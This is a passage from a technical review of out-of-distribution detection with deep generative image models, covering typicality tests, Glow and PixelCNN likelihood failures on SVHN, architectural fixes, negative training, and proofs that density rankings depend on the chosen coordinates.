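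The typicality test detects SVHN house numbers reliably in batches of ten images, but not in batches of two. Averaging over $M$ images shrinks the spread of the average by a factor of $\sqrt M$, so even a modest difference in mean likelihood becomes detectable in a large enough batch. The high detection rates are therefore weak evidence for the typical set explanation. An ordinary t-test, which only checks whether the batch and the training set have the same mean likelihood, did almost as well, flagging 44% of SVHN batches at $M=2$ and all of them at $M=10$. The difference in means had been clear since 2018. Large batches also assume that all the inputs come from one source, which is not guaranteed when a classifier serves many users.

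The test fails when the two datasets have similar mean likelihoods. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even at $M=150$. The similar likelihoods are enough to explain this result. Nalisnick and colleagues expected it because they regard CIFAR-10 as a subset of CIFAR-100, but the two datasets have different classes. With Glow trained on CelebA, CIFAR-10 images were closer to the average training likelihood than CelebA's own test images were, so no threshold could separate them correctly.

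Results also depend on the model. PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST gave NotMNIST letters almost the same distribution of likelihoods as clothing, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every batch size. With a VAE trained on the same images, the test flagged 99% at $M=2$. The true distribution of clothing images is the same in both cases, so the difference in detection rates must come from the models.

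### The model's typical set and the data's

Nalisnick and colleagues write about the typical set of the model. On this reading, images of house numbers lie in a region where Glow's density is high but its total probability is negligible. This is compatible with the error account, since the high density may itself be an estimation error. Zhang and colleagues observe that later authors took the claim to be about the typical set of the data. Only this second reading conflicts with the error account, because house numbers would then have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution and even a perfect model would fail. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) still gives the explanation in general terms, presenting the mismatch between high density and the typical set as an inherent limitation of the likelihood, and separately notes the challenge from estimation error.

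The two typical sets would coincide if the model were perfect, but there is evidence that they do not. Nalisnick and colleagues first considered estimating the entropy from images that the model generates, the natural choice for testing the model's typical set, but this worked much worse than using training images. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test caught no NotMNIST batches, even at $M=25$, where the estimate from training images caught them all. They attribute this mostly to the generated images having more widely spread likelihoods. If the model matched the data, generated and real images would have the same distribution of likelihoods, apart from sampling noise.

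Laine and Tomlin (2020), in *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions*, measured the mismatch using data from a known distribution, a mixture of 20 well-separated Gaussians in 100 dimensions. They fitted five mixtures of the same form to the data. Nearly all the real data lay in each fitted model's typical set, but only about 40% of each model's samples lay in the true distribution's typical set. The fitted models used only about 12 of their components to cover the 20 Gaussians, so they put density in the empty space between them. A typicality test would accept inputs from that space.

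Misspecification was not the cause, since the fitted models could represent the true distribution. Laine and Tomlin blame training that stops at a poor local optimum. They propose fitting several models and flagging any input that is atypical for at least one of them, because different models tend to put probability in different gaps in the data.

The success of a typicality test cannot show whether the very high density a model gives some OOD images belongs to the true distribution or is the model's mistake. Zhang and colleagues point out that even if the model is wrong, the likelihoods it gives those images are far from the average training likelihood. A two-sided test will therefore detect the images in either case.

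### Doubts from Glow's noise vectors

Choi and colleagues also used a Gaussian to argue that likelihood does not reliably indicate typicality, but they doubted that this fully explained the failure on SVHN. They tested the explanation by flagging images according to how far Glow's noise vector lay from the sphere of radius 55.4. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.075 to 0.744 but lowered it on CelebA from 0.756 to 0.229 and on reduced ImageNet images from 0.938 to 0.123.

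The likely reason is that the CIFAR-10 images were not on the sphere either. Glow mapped CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA to shells with mean radii between 42 and 54. If its density matched the CIFAR-10 distribution, the noise vectors of CIFAR-10 images would have a mean radius very close to 55.4. This mismatch is direct evidence of density estimation error, but it does not show that the error raises the likelihood of SVHN images. Nalisnick and colleagues tried the same method on batches and got erratic results. At $M=25$, it detected 35% of SVHN batches and all ImageNet batches. Their own test uses the full likelihood, which includes the log-determinant as well as the length of the noise vector.

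Choi and colleagues also doubted the typical set explanation because their ensemble score detected SVHN perfectly. For an ensemble of Gaussians fitted to Gaussian data, this score is highest at the centre and falls steadily with distance, just as the density does, so it should miss atypical inputs near the peak. But Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce the SVHN result with five Glows. SVHN's scores overlapped with CIFAR-10's or exceeded them, and changing the optimiser or stopping training early made no difference. Wang and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.14 on the same pair of datasets with VAEs. The ensemble result is therefore weak evidence against typicality, and it also supports the error account less than it seemed to.

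### Results on single images

Wang and colleagues tested the two-sided idea on one image at a time, which is the usual task. Their two-sided score is the distance between an image's log-likelihood and the median for in-distribution images. They compared it with density scoring, using autoregressive networks and a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixel values. The table gives AUROCs. TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet photographs.

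| Training set | Out-distribution | Autoregressive, density | Autoregressive, two-sided | Gaussian, density | Gaussian, two-sided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
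| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The two-sided score fixes the worst failures of density scoring but usually does somewhat worse where density scoring already worked. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.42 on MNIST and 0.36 on FashionMNIST.

These results fall well short of the near-perfect detection in the two-Gaussian example. The average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow was about 2,300 nats, twice the gap in that example. A two-sided test would separate the datasets almost perfectly if the log-likelihoods of photographs were as concentrated as a Gaussian's, within a few dozen nats of their average. An AUROC around 0.7 or 0.8 implies that the log-likelihoods of ordinary CIFAR-10 images vary by amounts comparable to the gap.

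*Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) shows a related departure from the Gaussian picture. Under its model, the log-probabilities of 50,000 ImageNet test images mostly follow a skewed Gumbel distribution, but greyscale photographs produce a second peak at much higher values. A two-sided test would tend to flag these photographs, although they belong to the dataset. An earlier model did not show the second peak, so the peak may reflect the model more than the images.

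The plain Gaussian in Wang and colleagues' table fails in the same way as the deep networks, and more severely on SVHN. They infer that the failure may come from the geometry of high-dimensional probability rather than a defect in deep models. The result shows that pixel means and correlations are enough to produce the reversal. It does not rule out error in the deep models, because a single Gaussian describes photographs very poorly and better models may make the same mistakes.

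They also proposed a different test. In a standard Gaussian, a vector that repeats the same two numbers throughout will lie exactly on the annulus if their squares average 1. It passes the typicality test, although its pattern is obvious. To catch such patterns, the test predicts each pixel value from the preceding ones and examines the scaled prediction errors. For in-distribution images and a correct predictor, these errors are white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. The test statistic is

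$$Q_{\mathrm{BP}}=d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2},$$

where $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ places apart. A high value suggests that the image has structure the model did not learn to predict. The test needs only the average prediction for each pixel, so errors elsewhere in the density matter less. Its AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.97 for the autoregressive networks on the six pairs, and between 0.67 and 0.99 for the Gaussian. Since even the Gaussian version works, simple texture differences are enough to separate most of these datasets. When Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and a subset of CIFAR-100 without overlapping classes, the white noise test reached only 0.58 with the autoregressive network, and the two-sided score reached 0.57.

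To see whether models get the density of OOD inputs right, they then ran a test in which the true density was known. They treated a VAE trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution, drew 80,000 samples, and trained other models on them. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's hidden variables to zero, which moves those variables towards the peak of their Gaussian distribution. The true density was higher on these outliers than on ordinary samples. PixelCNN++ also gave the outliers higher likelihoods. So did an energy-based model, a network that outputs an unnormalised log-density, but its scores for the two groups overlapped much more than the true ones. Energy-based models had seemed more trustworthy because they sometimes give SVHN lower likelihoods than CIFAR-10. In this experiment, the energy-based model's smaller reversal was a sign that its density was less accurate. As with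 Zhang and colleagues' Glow experiment, the conclusion applies to an artificial distribution, and here the researchers chose the outliers so that the true density would be high on them.

Researchers still use the typicality score on single inputs. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the score with $M=1$, calls this the most difficult scenario, and reports significant gains on SVHN and artificial images. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) uses the score as one of the baselines for recordings of brain activity, alongside density of states estimation, which combines several statistics.

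### Is the typical set an arbitrary choice?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical set is not uniquely suited to OOD detection. For long sequences of independent binary values, each equal to one with probability 75%, the typical set consists of sequences with close to 75% ones. The all-ones sequence is the most probable single sequence, but it is not in the typical set. Replacing one sequence in this set that has 75% ones with the all-ones sequence gives a new set of the same size with slightly higher probability. If a set should define normal inputs because it is small and holds nearly all the probability, the new set is a better choice, and it counts the all-ones sequence as normal.

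The argument is correct and extends beyond a single exchange. Repeatedly replacing less probable sequences with more probable ones eventually produces the set of the most probable sequences, which is the region density scoring accepts. Nalisnick and colleagues themselves note that the typical set is not the smallest set with high probability. The typical set therefore cannot serve as the definition of in-distribution on those grounds alone.

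This is a weaker objection to using a two-sided test. With 3,072 values, the all-ones sequence has a probability of about $10^{-384}$, and the particular sequence removed has a probability of about $10^{-750}$, so flagging either one would cause practically no false alarms. The choice of which to flag depends on which one an out-distribution is likely to produce. Constant or very simple inputs are a common kind of fault, whereas an out-distribution concentrated on one arbitrary sequence with 75% ones would be strange. The reason for flagging the all-ones sequence therefore comes from an expectation about out-distributions, not from the training distribution. Density scoring also depends on such an expectation, namely that the out-distribution is uniform.

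### When the typicality test has no power

Zhang and colleagues also claim that the typicality test does no better than chance whenever a test based on log-likelihood does no better than chance. They reason that subtracting the constant $\hat H$ only shifts and rescales the scores. This overlooks the absolute value in

$$T(x)=\big|-\log p(x)-\hat H\,\big|,$$

which changes the ranking. In the two-Gaussian example, density scoring is far worse than chance and the typicality test is almost perfect. The claim also fails when density scoring has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Let half of the out-distribution's samples have variance 0.25 and the other half variance 4. Density scoring ranks the first half above nearly all in-distribution samples and the second half below them, which averages to chance. The typicality test catches both halves, because their log-densities are about 1,152 nats above and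 4,608 nats below the average.

For single inputs, the test is useless at every threshold when $T(x)$ has the same distribution for in-distribution and OOD inputs, which happens whenever their log-likelihoods have the same distribution. Zhang and colleagues give a correct example in two dimensions, moving each sample from a Gaussian onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. A similar example works with images. Sorting 3,072 values drawn from a standard Gaussian turns static into a smooth gradient but leaves $\|x\|^2$ unchanged, so the log-densities have exactly the same distribution as before. Neither density scoring nor the typicality test can detect the change, even with a perfect model.

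## How architecture and training can cause the failure, from 2019

The nested Gaussians show that a perfect density can fail in principle. From 2019, several groups looked for a cause in the models themselves. They examined what the networks learn that makes them assign such high probability to images of house numbers, and tested whether a different architecture or training loss would rank the images correctly.

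### A model too simple for its data

Song, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*, argue that we should expect the reversal if the models are misspecified. Their one-dimensional example, like the earlier one, fits a single Gaussian to two clusters, here centred at −1 and +1, each with a variance of 0.01. The fitted Gaussian has a density of 0.399 at 0 but only 0.242 at the cluster centres, even though the true density at 0 is below $10^{-21}$.

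Zhang and colleagues note that maximum likelihood favours distributions that are too spread out, because the model cannot give zero density where data occur. In the example, a Gaussian narrow enough to exclude 0 would also exclude one of the clusters.

The error in this example comes entirely from misspecification, and Song and colleagues think that image models are probably misspecified too. But a flow with millions of parameters is far more flexible than a single Gaussian. The example also does not explain why the images with excessive likelihoods are smooth, which requires an account of what the networks compute.

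### Coupling layers as pixel predictors

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied the coupling layers of RealNVP and Glow. If $x_a$ are the values that a layer copies and $x_b$ those it changes, the new values are

$$y_b=\big(x_b+t(x_a)\big)\odot e^{s(x_a)}.$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ from $x_a$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The log-likelihood includes the sum of the log-scales, so training favours a large $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies $y_b$, and large values have low density under the Gaussian noise distribution. When $s$ is large, $y_b$ can stay small only if $x_b+t(x_a)$ is close to zero, so $-t(x_a)$ must be a good prediction of $x_b$.

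A simplified case shows how much a good prediction is worth. Suppose that $y_b$ goes straight to the standard Gaussian and that the prediction errors have standard deviation $\sigma$. Each value then contributes on average

$$s-\tfrac12e^{2s}\sigma^2-\tfrac12\log2\pi,$$

which is largest when $s=-\log\sigma$. The contribution is then $-\log\sigma$ plus a constant, so halving the prediction error adds one bit per value. By this rough measure, SVHN's advantage of 1.075 bits per dimension over CIFAR-10 means that the flow predicts the pixels of house numbers with errors a little under half as large.

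This also works on unfamiliar images. RealNVP's standard masks, which determine the values each layer transforms, follow a checkerboard pattern, so the network predicts each pixel from the ones next to it. Other layers rearrange every 2 × 2 block of pixels into separate channels and predict some channels from the rest, so they also predict pixels from their neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues plotted the predictions of a RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST and found them accurate for handwritten digits too. The log-scales were largest in plain backgrounds, where the network only has to predict that a pixel surrounded by black is black.

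Kirichenko and colleagues also found that layers can pass information to one another, which they call co-adaptation. They trained a three-layer flow on images of clothing, using horizontal masks, so that each layer transforms one half of the image using the other half. The first layer predicted the bottom half poorly, but the next two produced almost perfect reconstructions, even for digits. A network trained only on clothing cannot work out the top of a digit from the bottom, so the first layer must have stored information about the top half in the bottom half for the second layer to decode. The researchers suspect the same happens with standard masks, but they demonstrated it only with horizontal ones.

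A flow's noise vectors also retain the layout of the image, and the edges of an unfamiliar digit remain visible in them. The researchers used a flow trained on celebrity faces to encode a house-number image, then resampled the noise for a 10 × 10 square in the middle. A face appeared in the square, while the rest of the image hardly changed. The flow had learned what faces look like, but this did little to lower the likelihood it assigned to house numbers.

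The likelihood of unfamiliar images can also depend heavily on batch normalization, which rescales a network's internal values by their mean and variance. During training, these statistics come from the current batch of images. Afterwards, they are normally fixed averages from the training set. Song and colleagues took a RealNVP trained on CIFAR-10 and scored batches both ways without changing its learned parameters. Switching from the fixed averages to the current batch's statistics raised CIFAR-10 images only from 3.48 to 3.51 bits per dimension, but raised SVHN images from 2.44 to 11.10. However, the scores that use batch statistics are not a fair test of density scoring on single images, because each image's score depends on the others in its batch.

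### Local detail outweighs content

Autoregressive models predict each pixel from earlier ones by design, so the same reasoning applies to them even though they have no coupling layers. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured how much local prediction accounts for a whole image's likelihood. They trained Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images. Any two of these models ranked images in nearly the same order, with rank correlations above 0.96. Likelihoods from a modified Glow that processed only separate 8 × 8 patches correlated above 0.95 with those of the full model. Even scores from a histogram of the differences between each pixel and the average of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood correlated above 0.83.

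They also separated texture from content using the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Combining the amplitudes of one image's waves with the phases of another's produces an image that looks much more like the second. But its likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of the first image, and less than 0.05 with that of the second.

These results help explain why features specific to dogs and trucks contribute so little to the likelihood. The Glow trained on Tiny Images averaged 3.41 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10, and one trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch averaged 3.40. Fine-tuning the Tiny Images model on CIFAR-10 lowered its average to 3.36, a gain of about 150 bits per image. By comparison, SVHN's advantage over CIFAR-10 under the original Glow was about 3,300 bits. Learning what distinguishes CIFAR-10 from other photographs therefore improves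 the training objective only slightly, and most of the improvement during training comes from modelling texture that all photographs share.

If local detail masks the useful information, a score based on wider structure should work better. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) tests this with a PixelCNN++ score based on long-range dependencies between pixels, and reports an AUROC of about 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. PixelCNN++ therefore captures structure that distinguishes the two datasets, but the plain likelihood gives that structure too little weight.

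Local prediction may also explain why image complexity affects the likelihood bounds of diffusion models, which have no coupling layers. The effect is especially strong at low noise levels, where the network restores fine detail from surroundings that are still visible, much like predicting a pixel from its neighbours. The 2026 energy-based model of ImageNet gave unusually high probabilities to greyscale photographs, which are also easy to predict because any one colour channel determines the other two.

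### Changing the architecture

If local prediction causes the reversal, making local prediction harder should reduce it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this in two ways, using RealNVP models. Their standard RealNVP trained on FashionMNIST had an AUROC of 0.108 on MNIST, and the one trained on CelebA had an AUROC of 0.063 on SVHN.

The first experiment compared masks in flows of equal size. With the checkerboard mask, the unfamiliar images had higher likelihoods, as before. The horizontal mask narrowed the gap, but the unfamiliar images still had higher likelihoods on average. A "cycle" mask, which predicts each quarter of the image from the previous quarter, makes stored information pass through several layers before it can be reused. With this mask, clothing scored higher than digits on average, but faces still scored slightly below house numbers.

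The other change was a bottleneck that forces the prediction network to compress its internal signal to $l$ numbers. With $l$ = 100, 50 or 10, the flow gave clothing higher likelihoods than digits, and the separation was clearer at 50 and 10 than at 100. At $l$ = 10, the network could no longer reproduce the hidden pixels of a digit, and its predictions in the middle layers began to resemble clothing. On CelebA, a bottleneck again narrowed the gap but did not quite reverse it. Kirichenko and colleagues show these comparisons as histograms and give no AUROCs, so the size of the improvement is hard to compare with other work.

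Zhang and colleagues say the modified flows improve detection but lower likelihood. This seems too pessimistic for the bottleneck, since Kirichenko and colleagues report that as $l$ decreased, the likelihood of digits fell while that of clothing stayed the same. The flows were trained without any digits and modelled clothing about equally well, so this is some of the better evidence that the architecture determines the ranking. Still, the researchers designed the change knowing which failure they wanted to remove.

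The description does fit a fully connected Glow that Schirrmeister and colleagues built. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the image, which favours local patterns, whereas a fully connected network is not designed to treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones. When trained on FashionMNIST, the fully connected Glow reached an AUROC of 0.81 on MNIST, compared with 0.15 for the convolutional one. But it needed 4.8 bits per dimension to encode clothing images, compared with 2.9 for the convolutional Glow, a difference of about 1,490 bits per image. The fully connected Glow also had fewer layers and some fixed random components, so the two models differed in more than their use of convolutions.

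This result is consistent with both accounts. The ranking depends on the architecture, as expected under the error account. But the model closer to the true distribution, as measured by likelihood, was the worse detector, which is what one would expect if digits really had high density. The error account can also explain this, because likelihood on clothing measures accuracy only on clothing, and the convolutional model could be better there and worse on digits.

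Just and Ghosal (2019), in *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, found a similar trade-off. They trained two kinds of flow with fully connected networks: masked autoregressive flows (MAFs), which transform each value using all the preceding ones, and block neural autoregressive flows (BNAFs), which are more flexible. They also fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix. The table gives results for models trained on FashionMNIST and tested against MNIST. For the "rotated" columns, they first re-expressed the images in terms of the directions along which the data vary most.

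| Model | Log-likelihood of clothing | AUROC | Log-likelihood, rotated | AUROC, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 294 | 0.865 | – | – |
| Small MAF | 613 | 0.918 | 553 | 0.843 |
| Large MAF | 1,749 | 0.735 | 923 | 0.862 |
| BNAF | 1,906 | 0.50 | 1,406 | 0.83 |

The failures are milder than Glow's, but the AUROCs come from a logistic regression on the likelihood. The regression can use the likelihood in either direction, so a reversal would not appear as an AUROC below 0.5. Every model except the unrotated BNAF assigned higher average likelihood to clothing than to digits.

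The rotated results allow a cleaner comparison because rotation preserves volume and so leaves the true density at every image unchanged. BNAF's AUROC still rose from 0.50 to 0.83, so the difference must come from the model and its training. Just and Ghosal attribute the failures mainly to optimisation, but reducing optimisation error should raise the likelihood of clothing, which instead fell by 500. The rotation seems to have led training to a different solution that fits clothing worse but separates digits better.

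On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Just and Ghosal report perfect separation for both MAFs and the Gaussian, but Wang and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.02 for a Gaussian on the same pair. Fitting a Gaussian involves no random initialisation or difficult optimisation, so the two groups probably prepared the images or computed the covariance differently. Just and Ghosal's Gaussian gives SVHN an average log-likelihood of about −199,300, against 5,060 for CIFAR-10, which is extreme enough to suggest such a difference. Until someone reconciles the two results, the CIFAR-10 experiments are weak evidence that dense networks solve the problem.

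Just and Ghosal also argue that digits do not lie inside the clothing data, because a plane can separate the two datasets completely. A network with three hidden units could also distinguish SVHN from CIFAR-10, with 99.1% accuracy on SVHN and 95.6% on CIFAR-10. These results undermine the claim that one dataset "sits inside" the other, which was based on comparing pixel means and variances, but they do not show that the true density is low on digits. The nested Gaussians are also easy to separate by vector length, yet even the exact density ranks them in the wrong order.

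### Negative training

Another way to find out whether a model can rank the images correctly is to train it to do so. Kirichenko and colleagues trained RealNVP to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x\in D}\log p_\theta(x)-\frac{1}{N'}\sum_{x\in D'}\log p_\theta(x)\,\mathbf 1[\log p_\theta(x)>c].$$

Here $D$ contains the $N$ in-distribution images and $D'$ contains the OOD images. The indicator $\mathbf 1$ drops an OOD image from the sum once its log-likelihood is below $c$, and $N'$ is the number of OOD images still above $c$. The flow clearly separated the two datasets in every pair tested, including CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

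Zhang and colleagues trained five PixelCNN++ models on FashionMNIST by maximum likelihood and five with a similar objective that also lowered the likelihood of MNIST.

| Training | Log-likelihood of FashionMNIST test images | AUROC on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −1550 ± 6 | 0.097 ± 0.004 |
| Negative training | −1562 ± 7 | 1.000 ± 0.000 |

The difference of 12 nats is about 0.02 bits per dimension. PixelCNN++ can therefore represent a density that models clothing almost as well and ranks every digit below the clothing. Limited capacity is the main cause in the single-Gaussian example, but it cannot be for this pair. The models that failed at detection had slightly higher likelihood, so ordinary optimisation error does not explain the result either, and maximising likelihood does not select the density that works as a detector.

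The experiment does not show that the true density is low on digits. The researchers supplied the digits and trained the model to lower its density on them, so the result would be the same even if the true density there were high. In the example with nested Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions, the narrow out-distribution lies about 28 from the centre, where the training density is far above its typical value. Suppose negative training cut the model's density to almost nothing within a distance of 40 from the centre. The model would become a less accurate density estimate, yet its AUROC would rise from almost 0 to almost 1. Its average likelihood would barely change, because the training distribution has less than $10^{-115}$ of its probability in that ball.

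### Why maximum likelihood leaves the ranking open

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that the likelihood a model assigns to its training images does not determine whether it ranks them above OOD images. For any bounded density $p$, finite training set, finite set of OOD images and level $c$, there is another density that equals $p$ on every training image and is at least $c$ on every OOD image. They construct it by keeping $p$ inside balls around the training images, small enough to hold at most half the probability, and spreading the rest evenly over a region of volume $1/(2c)$ around the OOD images. That region receives at least half the probability, so the density there is at least $c$.

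This density would be useless in practice because it assigns zero density to nearly all new images from the training distribution. But even good likelihoods on held-out images don't determine how a model ranks them against out-of-distribution images, since a small enough region can have very high density while containing almost no probability.

This also makes it hard to divide the error into misspecification, finite-sample error and optimisation error, because a large mistake on digits may contribute almost nothing to any of the three terms.

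Finite-sample error could still matter, because a limited training set is compatible with many densities. Daxberger and Hernández-Lobato (2019), in *Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, make this argument and propose to use disagreement between models as the detection score. They draw $M$ sets of parameters that fit the data plausibly and compute

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{\sum_m w_m^2},\qquad w_m=\frac{p(x|\theta_m)}{\sum_k p(x|\theta_k)}.$$

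The score is $M$ when all the models give $x$ the same likelihood and close to 1 when one model gives it a far higher likelihood than the rest. Low values therefore suggest an OOD input. This method reportedly detects OOD inputs better than earlier methods on common benchmarks.

But disagreement between models doesn't explain why they nearly all err in the same direction. The AUROC of Zhang and colleagues' five ordinary PixelCNN++ models varied by only 0.004, although each started from different random parameters. More training images do not obviously help. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained Glow on a million Tiny Images, twenty times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and it still gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 (2.34 bits per dimension against 3.41, where lower means more likely). This is not a direct test, since Tiny Images is a broader distribution than CIFAR-10. Together,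 though, the results suggest that the training data do not fix which images get higher likelihoods, and that the architecture determines this in a consistent way.

### Training with broader outliers

Negative training on one dataset does not carry over reliably to others. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to separate CIFAR-10 from CelebA, SVHN still had about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Training it to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN left the same problem with CelebA. A detector that needs examples of each out-of-distribution dataset in advance is of little use for unfamiliar inputs.

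Outlier exposure, which trains against a large and varied collection of outliers, generalises better. Hendrycks and colleagues improved detection on other datasets as well as SVHN, raising the average AUROC of their PixelCNN++ over eight out-distributions from 0.658 to 0.837. In related experiments with classifiers, they found that the variety of the outliers mattered, and that training images with added noise were not useful as outliers.

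Schirrmeister and colleagues developed another outlier loss. It treats the difference in log-likelihood between the CIFAR-10 Glow and a general Glow trained on Tiny Images as the output of a classifier, which should assign Tiny Images to the general model. The table gives AUROCs for the CIFAR-10 model's plain likelihood, including results with the margin loss that Hendrycks and colleagues introduced.

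| Out-distribution | No outliers | Margin loss | Classifier-style loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.088 | 0.842 | 0.955 |
| LSUN | 0.693 | 0.820 | 0.949 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.723 | 0.849 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is the least surprising, since its images come from the same collection as the outliers. The gains on SVHN and LSUN show that a model can learn to give low likelihoods to kinds of images it was not specifically trained against. But the added loss rewards the model for separating CIFAR-10 from other pictures, whether or not this brings it closer to the true density. The improved detectors depend on the researchers' assumption about which inputs count as outliers, which they built in through their choice of images.

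## Proofs that a perfect density model can still fail, 2020 and 2021

Changing a model's architecture or training changes which images it ranks as normal, but cannot show how the true density would rank them. Two groups studied this question with proofs. Le Lan and Dinh argue that even the true density depends on an arbitrary choice of how to describe an object. Zhang and colleagues prove that no detector, with or without a generative model, works against every out-distribution.

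### Density depends on the description

Pixel values are one of many ways to represent an image. Researchers have trained classifiers on JPEG files, encrypted images and features from other networks without changing the labels. An invertible change of format loses no information, so a classifier with unlimited data and capacity should give the same result in every format. Le Lan and Dinh apply this reasoning to anomaly detection. Their invariance principle states that, with infinite data and capacity, the result should not change under any continuous invertible map of the inputs.

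Density scoring violates the principle. By the change-of-variables formula already used for flows, a map $f$ that turns the description $x$ into $z=f(x)$ divides the density by the factor by which it stretches the space around $x$:

$$p_Z(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

If $f$ is linear, such as a rotation or a change of units, the determinant is the same everywhere and the ranking of inputs by density does not change. A nonlinear map stretches some regions more than others, and density falls most where the stretching is greatest.

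Ordinary image formats involve such maps. Image files usually store brightness as roughly the 1/2.2 power of the physical light intensity, but some software works with the intensity itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, converting from intensity to the file's scale stretches values around 0.01 about 11 times as much as values around 0.8. An image of the darker values therefore loses about 3.4 bits per dimension relative to an image of the brighter ones, which is three times the gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under Glow. The conversion would probably change the gap itself much less, because the two datasets have similar average brightness.

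A change of coordinates also affects the earlier question of whether the centre of a high-dimensional Gaussian is anomalous. Spherical coordinates describe each point by its distance $r$ from the centre and a set of angles. Changing from Cartesian to spherical coordinates introduces a factor of $r^{D-1}$ through the determinant, and the volume of a thin shell grows by the same factor. The density of $r$ therefore peaks at the radius of the typical set and is zero at the centre. Density scoring in spherical coordinates flags the centre, much as the typicality test does in Cartesian coordinates.

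### Giving the same data any density

Le Lan and Dinh use three constructions to show how much a change of coordinates can alter a density. All three assume that the density is positive everywhere on a convex space.

The first construction makes the density constant. It replaces each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the coordinates before it:

$$z_d=\Pr(X_d\le x_d\mid x_1,\dots,x_{d-1}).$$

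Because $z_d$ does not depend on later coordinates, the matrix of derivatives is triangular and its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is a conditional density, so the determinant equals $p_X(x)$. The density of $z$ is $p_X(x)$ divided by this determinant, which is 1 throughout the unit cube. Density scoring then gives every input the same score. The typicality test also fails, since every log-density equals the average.

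The second construction gives the data any density we like. Choose a continuous score $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. Leave every coordinate alone except the last, and replace that one with

$$z_D=\int_0^{x_D}\frac{p_X(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt.$$

The determinant is $p_X(x)/s(x)$, so the new density at $f(x)$ is $s(x)$. The score does not have to integrate to one over the old coordinates, because the map also changes the volume of the space.

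This makes it possible to make both tests fail even with a perfect model. If a ball $A$ contains only normal inputs and has probability $\alpha<0.5$, a map can give $s=0.1$ inside the ball and $s=1$ outside, with the edge slightly smoothed. Density scoring then ranks the inputs in $A$ as the least normal, below every real anomaly. The typicality test makes the same error. Ignoring the smoothing, the entropy is $2.3\alpha$ nats, and the negative log-density differs from it by $2.3\alpha$ outside the ball and by a larger amount, $2.3(1-\alpha)$, inside. Some other map would give all the anomalies low density, but finding it would require knowing which inputs are anomalies.

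One might hope to prevent this by fixing the distribution in advance. Flows and VAEs, for instance, map images to a standard Gaussian, whose shape everyone knows. Le Lan and Dinh's third result is that this isn't enough in two or more dimensions. For any two points $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ inside the space, a continuous invertible map exists that exchanges them and leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was. The proof builds the map in four steps:

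1. Map the data to the uniform cube.
2. Stretch the cube linearly until a ball centred midway between the two points contains both of them and lies inside the stretched cube.
3. Rotate the inside of the ball by an angle that depends on the distance from its centre. The angle is 180 degrees at the distance of the two points, which therefore change places, and falls to zero at the ball's surface.
4. Undo the first two steps.

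The rotation preserves volume, so the uniform distribution stays uniform, and undoing the first two steps restores the original distribution. The entropy is also unchanged. Yet the objects originally at $x_{\text{in}}$ and $x_{\text{out}}$ have swapped densities. We therefore can't tell which images are near the centre just from knowing that a flow's noise vectors are perfectly Gaussian.

### An image with white pixels

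Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary colour values. They draw 15,625 pixels independently from a known distribution and arrange them in a 125 × 125 square. Each pixel has three colour values. Nearly all pixels are black, with each value uniform between 0 and 10. A few are white, with values between 255 and 256, and even fewer are dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. The probabilities are $\beta=10^{-4}$ for dark grey, $(1-\beta)\alpha$ for white and $(1-\beta)(1-\alpha)$ for black.

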